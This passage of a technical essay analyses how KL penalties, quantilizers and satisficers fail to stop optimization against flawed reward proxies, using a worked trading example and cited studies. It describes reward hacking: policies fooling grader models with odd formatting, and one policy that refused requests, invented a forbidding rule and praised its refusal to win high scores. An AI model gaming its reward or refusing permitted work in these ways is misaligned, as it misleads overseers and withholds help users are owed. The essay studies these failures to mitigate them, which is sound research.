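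With $\beta = 0.1$, the trading agent multiplies the traders' frequencies for A, B, C and X by $e^{0.2}$, $e^{0.4}$, $e^{0.6}$ and $e^{2}$, then rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.41, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.05. The mean score is 4.44 and the penalty is 0.53, so the penalized score is 3.91. But the agent's mean true utility is -1.56, compared with 2.34 for the traders.

| β | Probability of X | Mean score | Penalized score | Mean true utility |
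|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (copy the traders) | 0.01 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 2.34 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 3.87 | 3.69 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.44 | 3.91 | -1.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 7.28 | 4.76 | -18.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 13.2 | 6.53 | -55.1 |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the agent crashes the market five times as often as the traders do. The penalty hardly discourages this, because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of the density ratio and weights it by how often the agent takes the action, and crashes are still rare. In this example the agent does worse than the traders at every positive $\beta$, so the designers would do best to ignore the proxy.

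The penalty fully protects against actions that the reference behaviour never includes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. This is little help with a language model, which gives almost every possible text some probability. The protection also weakens quickly as the false score rises. If X scored 200 instead of 20, the agent's probability of choosing it would stay at 5% only if the traders chose it about once in 6.6 billion times. The reference frequency has to fall exponentially as the score rises, whereas under info-gap a tenfold increase in the score required a roughly proportionate increase in the error weight.

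### The penalty as a worst case over rewards

Although the penalty looks like a device for imitating the traders, it is also an exact form of worst-case choice. Let $T$ be the true utility and $\Delta = S - T$ the error in the score. For any policy and any error,

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta \Delta}\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\beta\Delta - \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\Big] \;=\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_0).$$

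To get the first step, rewrite the average under $\pi_0$ as an average under $\pi$, which brings in a factor of $\pi_0/\pi$, and then use Jensen's inequality to move the logarithm inside. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[T] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) - \frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta\Delta}\big].$$

If the exponential average $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}]$ is at most 1, the last term cannot lower the bound, and the mean true utility is at least the penalized score. The bound is also tight. The error $\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ has an exponential average of exactly 1 and makes the two sides equal. Therefore

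$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[S] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(\pi, \pi_0) \;=\; \min_{\Delta:\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta\Delta}] \le 1} \mathbb{E}_\pi[S - \Delta].$$

An agent that maximizes the penalized score is a maximin agent, and its uncertainty set contains every reward function $S - \Delta$ that meets the condition on $\Delta$.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved a general version of this for agents that make sequential decisions. Their result covers any concave objective, so it applies to many penalties besides KL. It involves an opponent who may alter the rewards but is penalised for doing so. When the agent has an entropy penalty, which is a KL penalty with a uniform reference, the opponent's penalty rises exponentially as it lowers a reward. In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022)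 replaced the opponent's penalty with a fixed limit on how it can alter the rewards. For a KL penalty, this limit is the condition above, which must hold in every state when decisions are sequential.

For the trading agent at $\beta = 0.1$, the worst reward function the opponent can choose lowers X's score by 16.09, C's by 2.09 and B's by 0.09, and raises A's by 1.91, so every plan is worth exactly 3.91. Brekelmans and colleagues explain this as an equilibrium of the game, in which the agent has no reason to prefer one plan to another. Husain and colleagues prove that a penalized policy is always optimal, in the ordinary sense, for its worst-case reward. This is a weak property in the trading example, because a policy that always crashes the market would also be optimal for that reward.

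### Which errors the guarantee covers

Suppose that the profit score overrates X by 10 and underrates A by 1. The exponential average is about 0.97, so the guarantee holds, and the mean true utility is 4.36, above 3.91. The condition is met only because the score underrates A. If the score overrated X and were right about everything else, the exponential average would be above 1 however small the error on X. By Jensen's inequality, the condition can hold only if the proxy does not overrate the reference behaviour on average.

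Errors slightly outside the set lower the bound only a little. An error of 10 on X alone lowers it by 0.17, and an error of 20 lowers it by 0.62. But the real error is 120, and X then contributes $0.01 \times e^{12}$, or about 1,628, to an average that should be at most 1. Underrating the other plans cannot compensate for that. Allowing for the error lowers the bound by about 74, from 3.91 to -70. The agent gets -1.56, so the bound is still correct, but it is too loose to rely on.

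A much stronger penalty makes the bound informative again. At $\beta = 0.01$, with the same error of 120, the bound guarantees a mean true utility of at least 1.27, and the agent actually gets 2.18. At this strength, it copies the traders almost exactly, with a mean score of 3.59 compared with their 3.54.

This rule uses the reference frequencies to allow larger errors on rare actions than on common ones, so the designers need not say which plans they distrust, as they must under maximin with error weights. At $\beta = 0.1$ the largest error the rule can ever allow on X is 46, compared with 7 on A. How well rarity indicates error depends on the case. It correctly counted against plan X, though far too weakly. If plan C misleads customers and the traders do the same, the penalty gives the agent no reason to stop.

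### Heavy-tailed errors

A language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers, so the question becomes how often very large errors occur among them. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{\lambda t}\, P(\Delta > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

The exponential average is then infinite at every $\beta$, and the bound above becomes minus infinity however strong the penalty is.

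Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this is a real weakness of the penalty and not just of the proof. If scores are heavy-tailed under the reference behaviour, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a policy with a mean score above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$. Their construction picks a high threshold $t$ and raises the chance of scoring above it to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the mean score, because the agent scores more than $t$ in a fraction $c/t$ of cases. The cost is roughly

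$$\frac{c}{t} \log \frac{1}{P(S > t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. To add 10 to its mean score, the agent can raise the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.15. Or it can raise the chance of scoring above a million to one in 100,000, which gives a KL divergence of only 0.0003. If the chance were $e^{-t}$ instead, both changes would give a KL divergence of about 10. Hu and Hong's result on infinite worst-case losses is the same fact applied to losses instead of scores.

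The agent's behaviour has hardly changed, since it does something unusual only once in 100,000 times. So if the true utility is light-tailed, its mean cannot rise much. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the divergence goes to zero, the mean score can go to infinity while the mean true utility approaches a value no higher than that of the reference behaviour. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The result also holds for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as long as the score depends only on the finished text.

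If the error $\Delta$ and the true utility $T$ are independent and both light-tailed, and $T$ has no upper limit, then the mean true utility instead grows without limit as the designers weaken the penalty. The agent multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta S} = e^{\beta T} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$. Because $T$ and $\Delta$ are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of $T$, so the true utility improves exactly as it would if the agent had optimized it directly.

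Independence is a demanding assumption, but weaker assumptions that sound sufficient may not be enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of true utility. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when true utility is between -1 and 1, and is always zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for high scores leaves the average true utility at zero.

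These theorems show that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to let both the score and the divergence grow, possibly with gains in true utility. They are more worried about methods that hold the divergence at a fixed level. Under such methods, an agent can raise its score by making its exploits more extreme, and stay within the limit by either exploiting less often or letting the quality of its other answers fall. Once exploits account for most of the score, letting quality fall lowers the score less than exploiting less often would.

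Capping the reward would rule out catastrophic Goodhart, but it can misspecify the objective in a new way. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a cap would remove a stock-trading agent's incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses. A cap also would not have helped with plan X, whose score of 20 is unremarkable. The error there is large because the plan's true utility is -100, and the agent ends up worse off than the traders, whereas in the theorem's case it would only do no better.

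### Accepting only high scores

The tail also matters for methods that don't use KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that acts like the reference behaviour but accepts only actions that score above a threshold $t$. They ask how the mean true utility changes as $t$ rises, again assuming that the error is independent of the true utility.

If the error's tail is heavy in a slightly stricter sense, and sufficiently heavier than the true utility's tail, the mean true utility returns to that of the reference behaviour because all the selection goes into finding large errors. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true utility has no upper limit, the mean true utility goes to infinity.

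When an action's true utility and an independent error add up to a large total, the likely cause depends on how heavy the error's tail is. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail, and an action passes if its total exceeds 1,000. An action with a true utility of 2 needs an error above 998 and one with a true utility of 0 needs an error above 1,000, so the better action is only 0.6% more likely to pass. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and the threshold is 10, the better action is about 80 million times more likely to pass. The full proof for heavy tails also has to show that other ways of passing, such as a moderately large true utility combined with a moderately large error, are too rare to matter.

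With only four plans there is no limit to take, but raising a threshold on the score has a similar effect. If the trading agent accepts only plans that score above 3, its true utility averages 2.68, slightly better than the traders'. With a threshold of 5, only C and X remain and the average falls to 0.7. With a threshold of 7, the agent always crashes the market.

### Measuring the tails of reward models

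Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the mean reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13, so it would not have caused catastrophic Goodhart. However, they could search only a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them.

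Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports that the upper tail of scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model, closely follows a normal curve, and illustrates this with 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also say that common open reward models often look light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were built for. But when the researchers trained a language model specifically to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, with a KL penalty in place, the rewards developed a noticeably heavier upper tail, so a measurement taken before training may not hold afterwards.

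Tails are also hard to measure. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied scores from a toxicity classifier, which run from 0 to 1. The upper limit made the tails seem very heavy, but they were light after a transformation removed it. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to change the shape of the tail substantially, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was a thirtieth as large. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way. The same problems could affect reward models, although these differ from toxicity classifiers.

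### Overoptimization

Experiments had already shown that the penalty is not enough, even if the tails are light. Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the idea of *overoptimization* in 2023, in work on small reward models. In their method, which many others have copied, a stronger "gold" model stands in for human judges and labels the data for a smaller proxy reward model. The researchers then train a policy on the proxy and score it with both models. As the policy moves away from the reference, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then falls.

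The trading agent produces the same curve if the traders choose X only once in 10,000 times and C correspondingly more often. Its mean true utility is 3.39 at $\beta = 0$, 3.60 at 0.1 and 3.65 at 0.2, then falls to 2.86 at 0.3 and -18.8 at 0.5. At first the agent gains by choosing C more often, and the crashes are too rare to cancel the gain. The mean score rises throughout, so an agent that sees only its score cannot tell where true utility peaks.

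Kwa and colleagues attribute the gap between these curves and their theorem to dependence between error and true utility. An answer may have a large positive error because of features that people dislike. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors mainly on answers that ramble. The researchers conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

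### How well the penalty works in recent experiments

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without the penalty on Qwen 2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters. When trained against a learned reward model, the largest model gave answers that beat the reference answers 52.8% of the time with the penalty and 44.2% without it.

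The difference was much larger when another language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 37.5% of the test problems before training, 1.9% after training without the penalty, and 55.5% after training with it. Without the penalty, the model had learned to fool the grader with odd formatting.

When a fixed rule checked the answers instead, the penalty left the larger model's accuracy about the same and lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's from 52.1% to 44.2%. A rule that compares an answer with the correct one gives the model less to exploit, so the penalty mostly reduces performance. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty for such tasks, while the developers of Kimi kept it for stability.

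Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, got a worse result. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges, of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. All the policies trained on judges that scored without reasoning first ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible score from their own judge while the gold score fell. Larger judges only delayed the hacking, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it. The two studies may differ partly because Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of the penalty for each model and, in the reward-model tests, stopped training early. The penalty slows over-optimisation, which helps if one knows when to stop training.

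The tail of the reward distribution also matters in practice. Zhang and colleagues made a light-tailed reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to a power of 6, 8 or 10, which leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged. Under the KL penalty, the gold score then rose and collapsed. It levelled off instead when they used Rényi divergences, a family that includes a relative of chi-squared divergence and penalises large density ratios more heavily. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting such a divergence also limits how far the mean reward can rise. This guarantee covers only the proxy reward, so the true objective could still fall sharply while the proxy's rise stays within the limit.

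A similar trade-off appears when a system chooses among finished answers without further training. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) drew up to 1,024 answers per question and used an imperfect reward model to choose among them. The exponential formula above eventually favoured answers with high scores but lower true quality. A more cautious rule based on chi-squared divergence was less prone to this but stopped improving early. Which rule worked better depended on how many of a question's answers scored close to the maximum.

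Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with *gradient regularization*, which steers training away from policies whose score changes sharply when the policy changes slightly. They argue that a sharp peak in the proxy is probably an error, because true quality should vary smoothly between similar answers. In the experiment with the fooled grader, this raised accuracy from 55.5% to 67.8%, and it beat the KL penalty in all their main comparisons. They acknowledge that it would not help with a flat error. For example, if every plan that moves the whole market scores about 20, there is no sharp peak to avoid.

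They also tested periodically replacing the reference with the current policy, which let a model move further and often improved results. For the trading agent, this would gradually remove the protection. After one round at $\beta = 0.1$, the agent chooses X 5% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference, the second round multiplies by $e^{\beta S}$ again, which is equivalent to starting with $\beta = 0.2$, and the agent chooses X 21% of the time. After a third round, it chooses X 57% of the time, although it never moves far from its latest reference.

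All of these experiments depend on a gold judge or a correct answer to reveal the damage. Liu and colleagues found that policies trained without a KL penalty on judges that *did* reason first scored very well with the gold judge. When they read the answers, they found that one of these policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high marks, and so did GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark of creative writing, where the policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time. An overoptimization curve drawn with either judge's scores would have shown no fall.

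## Quantilizers and satisficers

An agent with a KL penalty can still gain from every further increase in its score, but a *satisficer* gains nothing once its score reaches a threshold set by its designers. It accepts any plan that reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 3, the trading agent can take B, C or X. If it chose among them uniformly at random, it would crash the market a third of the time and have a mean true utility of -30.

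A threshold alone gives no protection, because a plan with a falsely high score passes as easily as a good one. Info-gap theory adds error weights to the threshold. In 2015, Jessica Taylor of MIRI used a reference behaviour instead, and called the resulting agent a *quantilizer*.

### Sampling from the top of the reference behaviour

A quantilizer ranks the options by score and samples from the top fraction $q$ of the reference behaviour:

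$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the cut-off falls partway through an option's probability, only the part above the cut-off counts. At $q = 1$, the agent copies the reference behaviour. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the options the reference behaviour includes.

The traders choose plan X 1% of the time and plan C 19% of the time, so these plans make up their top 20%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ multiplies both frequencies by five. In the table, a plan's *hidden cost* is its score minus its true utility. This difference is 120 for X and zero for the others.

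| q | A | B | C | X | Mean score | Mean hidden cost | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 3.54 | 1.2 | 2.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 5.08 | 2.4 | 2.68 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 6.70 | 6 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 8.80 | 24 | -15.2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 120 | -100 |

At $q = 0.5$ the agent does slightly better than the traders. It crashes the market twice as often, but it also drops plan A and chooses B and C twice as often, which more than makes up for the crashes. At $q = 0.2$ it does worse than the traders but better than the KL-penalized agent that also chose X 5% of the time and had a mean true utility of -1.56.

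The gains are small because these traders are not very safe. If they chose X only once in 10,000 times, and C correspondingly more often, a quantilizer with $q = 0.2$ would have a mean true utility of 5.95, almost as good as always choosing C.

### Why the hidden cost is limited

Let $c(a)$ be the hidden cost of option $a$, and assume for now that it is never negative. A quantilizer never takes an option more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference behaviour does, so

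$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_a \pi_q(a)\, c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\, c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The proof assumes only that $c$ is never negative, so the designers don't need to know which plans have hidden costs or what those costs are. The bound is exact in the trading example because the whole hidden cost falls on X, which the agent takes $1/q$ times as often as the traders do. If the cost fell on A instead, the agent would avoid it completely at $q = 0.5$.

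Under the same assumptions, no rule that guarantees the same limit on mean hidden cost has a higher mean score than the quantilizer. Suppose a rule takes some option $b$ more than $1/q$ times as often as the reference behaviour does. If the whole hidden cost falls on $b$, the rule's mean hidden cost is more than $1/q$ times the reference behaviour's. Any rule that keeps the limit for every possible $c$ must therefore take each option at most $1/q$ times as often as the reference behaviour does. The quantilizer has the highest mean score among these rules because it gives the best-scoring option as much probability as this constraint allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

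The designers still have to choose $q$, and they can pick the value that maximizes the quantilizer's guaranteed mean true utility. If the traders' mean hidden cost is at most $k$, this guarantee is the quantilizer's mean score minus $k/q$. With the correct value, $k = 1.2$, the best $q$ is 0.5 and the guarantee is 2.68. If $k$ is above 1.54, the agent should copy the traders.

Underestimating $k$ is dangerous. Designers who believed that $k$ was 0.3 would choose $q = 0.2$ and expect at least 5.2, but the agent would get 0.70. If they believed it was below 0.14, they would choose $q = 0.01$, and the agent would always crash the market. *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act in. It criticizes quantilization because lowering $q$ seems to improve performance until the approach fails, possibly suddenly, and because it is unclear how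 to estimate the expected error.

Taylor's post *Another view of quantilizers* derives the same agent by maximizing worst-case expected utility over a set of possible true utility functions. The set contains every utility function that never exceeds the proxy and falls short of it by at most $k$ on average under the reference behaviour. The maximin policy over this set is a quantilizer for some $q$. If doing nothing is worth zero, the agent should act only when its guaranteed expected utility is positive, which for the trading agent requires $k$ below 3.54.

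### Three assumptions about hidden reward

Taylor's theorem requires that the proxy never underrates a plan. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) drops this requirement. Carey defines a *robust reward problem*, in which an action's true utility is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it does not. Human demonstrations serve as the reference behaviour, and their mean implicit reward must be at least $-k$. A teacher may therefore leave something out of the instructions, but must then demonstrate it. The agent's goal is the best guaranteed utility over every implicit reward that fits this condition.

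If the implicit reward has an upper limit $u$, quantilizing gives the best guarantee:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[T] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[S] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\, u.$$

When $u = 0$, this is Taylor's result. A positive $u$ weakens the guarantee because hidden benefits in some demonstrations can mask larger hidden costs in others. In the trading example with $q = 0.5$ and $k = 1.2$, allowing hidden benefits of up to 1 lowers the guarantee from 2.68 to 1.68.

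If the implicit reward has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or maximization gives the best guarantee. Suppose no plan has a hidden cost above 120. A maximizer is then guaranteed at least $20 - 120 = -100$, and an agent that copies the traders is guaranteed at least $3.54 - 1.2 = 2.34$. A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ is guaranteed only -114.9. It never chooses A, so A could have a hidden benefit of 117.6 while B, C and X each have a hidden cost of 120, and the traders' average would still be -1.2. Imitation is best in this case, but if the largest possible hidden cost were 10, maximization would be best, with a guarantee of 10.

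If the implicit reward is unbounded above and below, only exact imitation of the demonstrators has any guarantee. Any other policy must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. An adversary can then assign a huge penalty to the first action and a reward to the second that keeps the demonstrators' average unchanged. As the penalty grows, the agent's average falls without limit.

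Carey also points out a weakness in agents that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of score and similarity to the demonstrations. They lack a quantilizer's protection, which depends on choosing at random. When there is a continuum of actions, each one has a reference probability of zero, so the chosen action could do any amount of hidden harm.

An upper limit is hard to justify when ordinary actions have large effects that nobody foresees. MIRI lists this among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly. Suppose half of what the traders do has side effects worth 1,000 and the other half has side effects worth -1,000. These effects average to zero for the traders, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ could happen to keep only the harmful half.

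### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three games in which the agent's score differed from its true performance.

| Game | Proxy | True performance | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Finishing in few steps | 901 |
| Hopper | How far the robot leans forward | Time and distance travelled | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

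To build each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction $q$, with $q$ as low as 0.01. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy, using five random seeds.

The maximizers gamed all three proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in every game.

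Plain imitation was harder to beat. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ beat it by a wide margin in Hopper, but larger values of $q$ brought no substantial improvement. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since only Video Pinball had an upper limit on the implicit reward.

Two features of the tests may explain the mismatch. The quantilizers had only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour, and the networks only approximated the top fraction of it. The top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from. In Hopper, the demonstrations that leaned furthest forward were also better by the true measure, so imitating them helped for reasons largely unrelated to the guarantee. These small experiments support quantilizing rather than maximizing a bad proxy, but give much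 weaker support for quantilizing rather than copying people.

### When the reference behaviour is unsafe

The guarantee is only relative to the reference behaviour, so a quantilizer can amplify harm that the reference behaviour already causes. Suppose again that plan C misleads customers and has a true utility of -10. The traders' mean true utility is then -0.70, and the mean for a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ is -3.40, because it misleads customers twice as often as the traders do.

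A model that imitates safe people may itself be unsafe. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a Bayesian model that weighs many hypotheses about how trusted humans act. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and afterwards predicts whichever actions maximize the agent's reward. Past data fit both equally well. If the variant takes $\Delta$ more bits to write as a computer program, the model gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

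Once such an event occurs, a policy can therefore get close to the maximum reward with a KL divergence of at most about $\Delta$ bits from the model, even if the humans would never act that way. More training data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem concerns KL limits, and they describe quantilization as closely related. The consequences for a quantilizer seem milder. If $\Delta$ is 20 and the model gives the maximizing behaviour a weight of about one in a million, a KL limit of 20 bits would allow the agent to behave that way every time. A quantilizer that samples whole policies with $q = 0.01$ would do so at most about one time in 10,000.

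Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks a human for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything it cannot rule out. This restores the formal protection, but the ideal version requires too much computation for them to test.

Designers could also combine several models, so that they don't have to trust any particular one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least $s$ of $n$ models are safe, without knowing which. In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer $y$ from it, and accepts the answer with probability

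$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities the models give } y}{\text{average of all } n \text{ probabilities}}.$$

The algorithm abstains if it accepts nothing in $R$ rounds. The chance of producing a given answer in one round is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to it, which cannot exceed the average probability assigned by the $s$ safest models. The total risk over $R$ rounds is therefore at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, which has the same form as the quantilizer's $1/q$ bound.

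Suppose two models imitate the traders exactly and a third always chooses X. Picking a model at random and following it would crash the market 34% of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ and five rounds would crash it 1.9% of the time, below the upper bound of 5%, and would abstain 3% of the time.

The method provides a safer reference behaviour but is not itself a quantilizer, because it has no proxy to pursue. A quantilizer could sample from its output, with a combined risk at most $R/q$ times that of the safe models. The main practical obstacle is that the algorithm often abstains when models give very different probabilities to the same text, which even harmless language models may do. Kalai and colleagues report experiments on artificial distributions and image generation, and leave ways to increase the overlap between the models' distributions mostly to future work. A follow-up,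 *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), describes a method that tracks which models seem unsafe for a task and excludes them.

### Long tasks

A quantilizer that makes many decisions can apply $q$ to each one separately, but the density ratios then multiply. With $q = 0.5$ at each of 10 steps, the agent can take a particular sequence of actions up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as often as the reference behaviour does.

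Suppose traders buy or sell with equal probability at each of 10 steps, and the market crashes only if they sell every time, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. If selling has the higher score, a quantilizer that applies $q = 0.5$ to the traders' behavior at each step always sells and so always crashes the market, although no single action is more than twice as likely as it was for the traders.

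Applying $q = 0.5$ to whole sequences limits the risk of a crash to 2 in 1,024, but the agent then sells only 6.2 times on average, compared with 5 for the traders. The step-by-step quantilizer averages 10 sales, but its guarantee puts no useful limit on the risk of a crash.

The step-by-step method is safe if the hidden costs of the steps add up and one step doesn't affect the next. Then each step's cost can at most double, so the total can at most double too. But the designers would have to know that no harm depends on a combination of steps, which is a strong claim about costs they have not identified.

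A compromise is to limit the occupancy measure, so that the agent's share of time in each state-action pair is at most $1/q$ times the reference share. This limits any harm that the state records. If the state includes the number of sales so far, the tenth sale in a row is a rare pair, and the agent can make it at most twice as often as the traders do. But the limit does not prevent the crash if the state records only today's price. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also extended quantilizing to agents that act over many steps, and left open how such an agent could set its own threshold.

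### Useful plans that people rarely choose

A quantilizer cannot make much use of a plan that the reference behaviour almost never includes. If a human would find a solution once in a million attempts, an agent that finds it reliably needs a $q$ of about one in a million. The bound then allows the agent's expected hidden cost to be up to about a million times the human's.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a 2022 post by Adam Jermyn, applies quantilization to a language model that imitates a good person. An agent that samples once is very unlikely to take over the world, but just as unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Taking more samples and keeping the best answer makes the agent more capable but less safe.

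It also matters whether harmful plans are rarer than useful ones near the top of the ranking. Suppose that once in 10,000 times the traders discover an honest plan that earns 10. X scores higher and is a hundred times more common, so at any $q$ the agent chooses X at least a hundred times as often as the honest plan.

Many tasks, however, do not need anything so rare. If an ordinary good worker's result would do, $q = 0.1$ may be enough, and the expected hidden cost is then at most ten times the worker's. Taylor proposed quantilizers for "limited optimization". For discoveries that no human would make, the guarantee is useful only if the reference behaviour is far safer than any human record could establish.

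### Quantilizing with language models

*Quantilization*, a reference page last edited in December 2024, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But *best-of-N* sampling, a common method for language models, comes close to a quantilizer. It draws $N$ answers from the model and returns the one with the highest score. It can return an answer $a$ only if $a$ is among the $N$ draws, which has a probability of at most $N \pi_0(a)$. The density ratio is therefore at most $N$, so best-of-N has the same limit on hidden cost as a quantilizer with $q = 1/N$.

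Best-of-2 gains less than the quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ under the same limit on the density ratio. With the trading plans, it has a mean score of 4.50 and a mean true utility of 2.11, compared with 5.08 and 2.68 for the quantilizer. Best-of-2 still chooses A whenever both draws are A, whereas the quantilizer never chooses it. To approximate a quantilizer more closely, a system can draw 100 answers and return a random one of the best 20. The density ratio is then at most 5, because each answer drawn has at most a one-in-20 chance of being returned.

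When the system chooses among $N$ complete answers, the density ratio is at most $N$, however long the text is. If the system chooses separately at each step of a long task, the limits for each step multiply. Choosing the best of four actions at each of 20 steps allows a density ratio of $4^{20}$, or about a trillion.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes correcting the scores in best-of-N instead of limiting how far the choice departs from the model's usual behaviour. The method subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers that look atypical, so that the corrected score is a cautious estimate of the true one. The penalty works like the error weights in the trading example, except that the system estimates it. It therefore protects against plan X only if the estimator rates X as sufficiently atypical.

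*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one reward, such as helpfulness, while requiring others, such as harmlessness, to stay above a threshold. It adjusts next-token probabilities as the model writes, so the model needs no further training. To show that meeting a threshold can be enough, the researchers scored answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from -36 to 0. GPT-4 judged about 90% of the answers scoring above -12 to be harmless.

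On a standard set of safety prompts, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness, again judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% higher than the best competing method's, while it met the harmlessness threshold. But SITAlign still maximizes its main reward, so the thresholds help against a misspecified objective only where a secondary reward measures what the main one omits. For example, a trading agent that maximized profit subject to a minimum stability score would avoid strategies that scored below the minimum, but it could still cause harms that neither profit nor the score measures.

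### Aspirations instead of maximization

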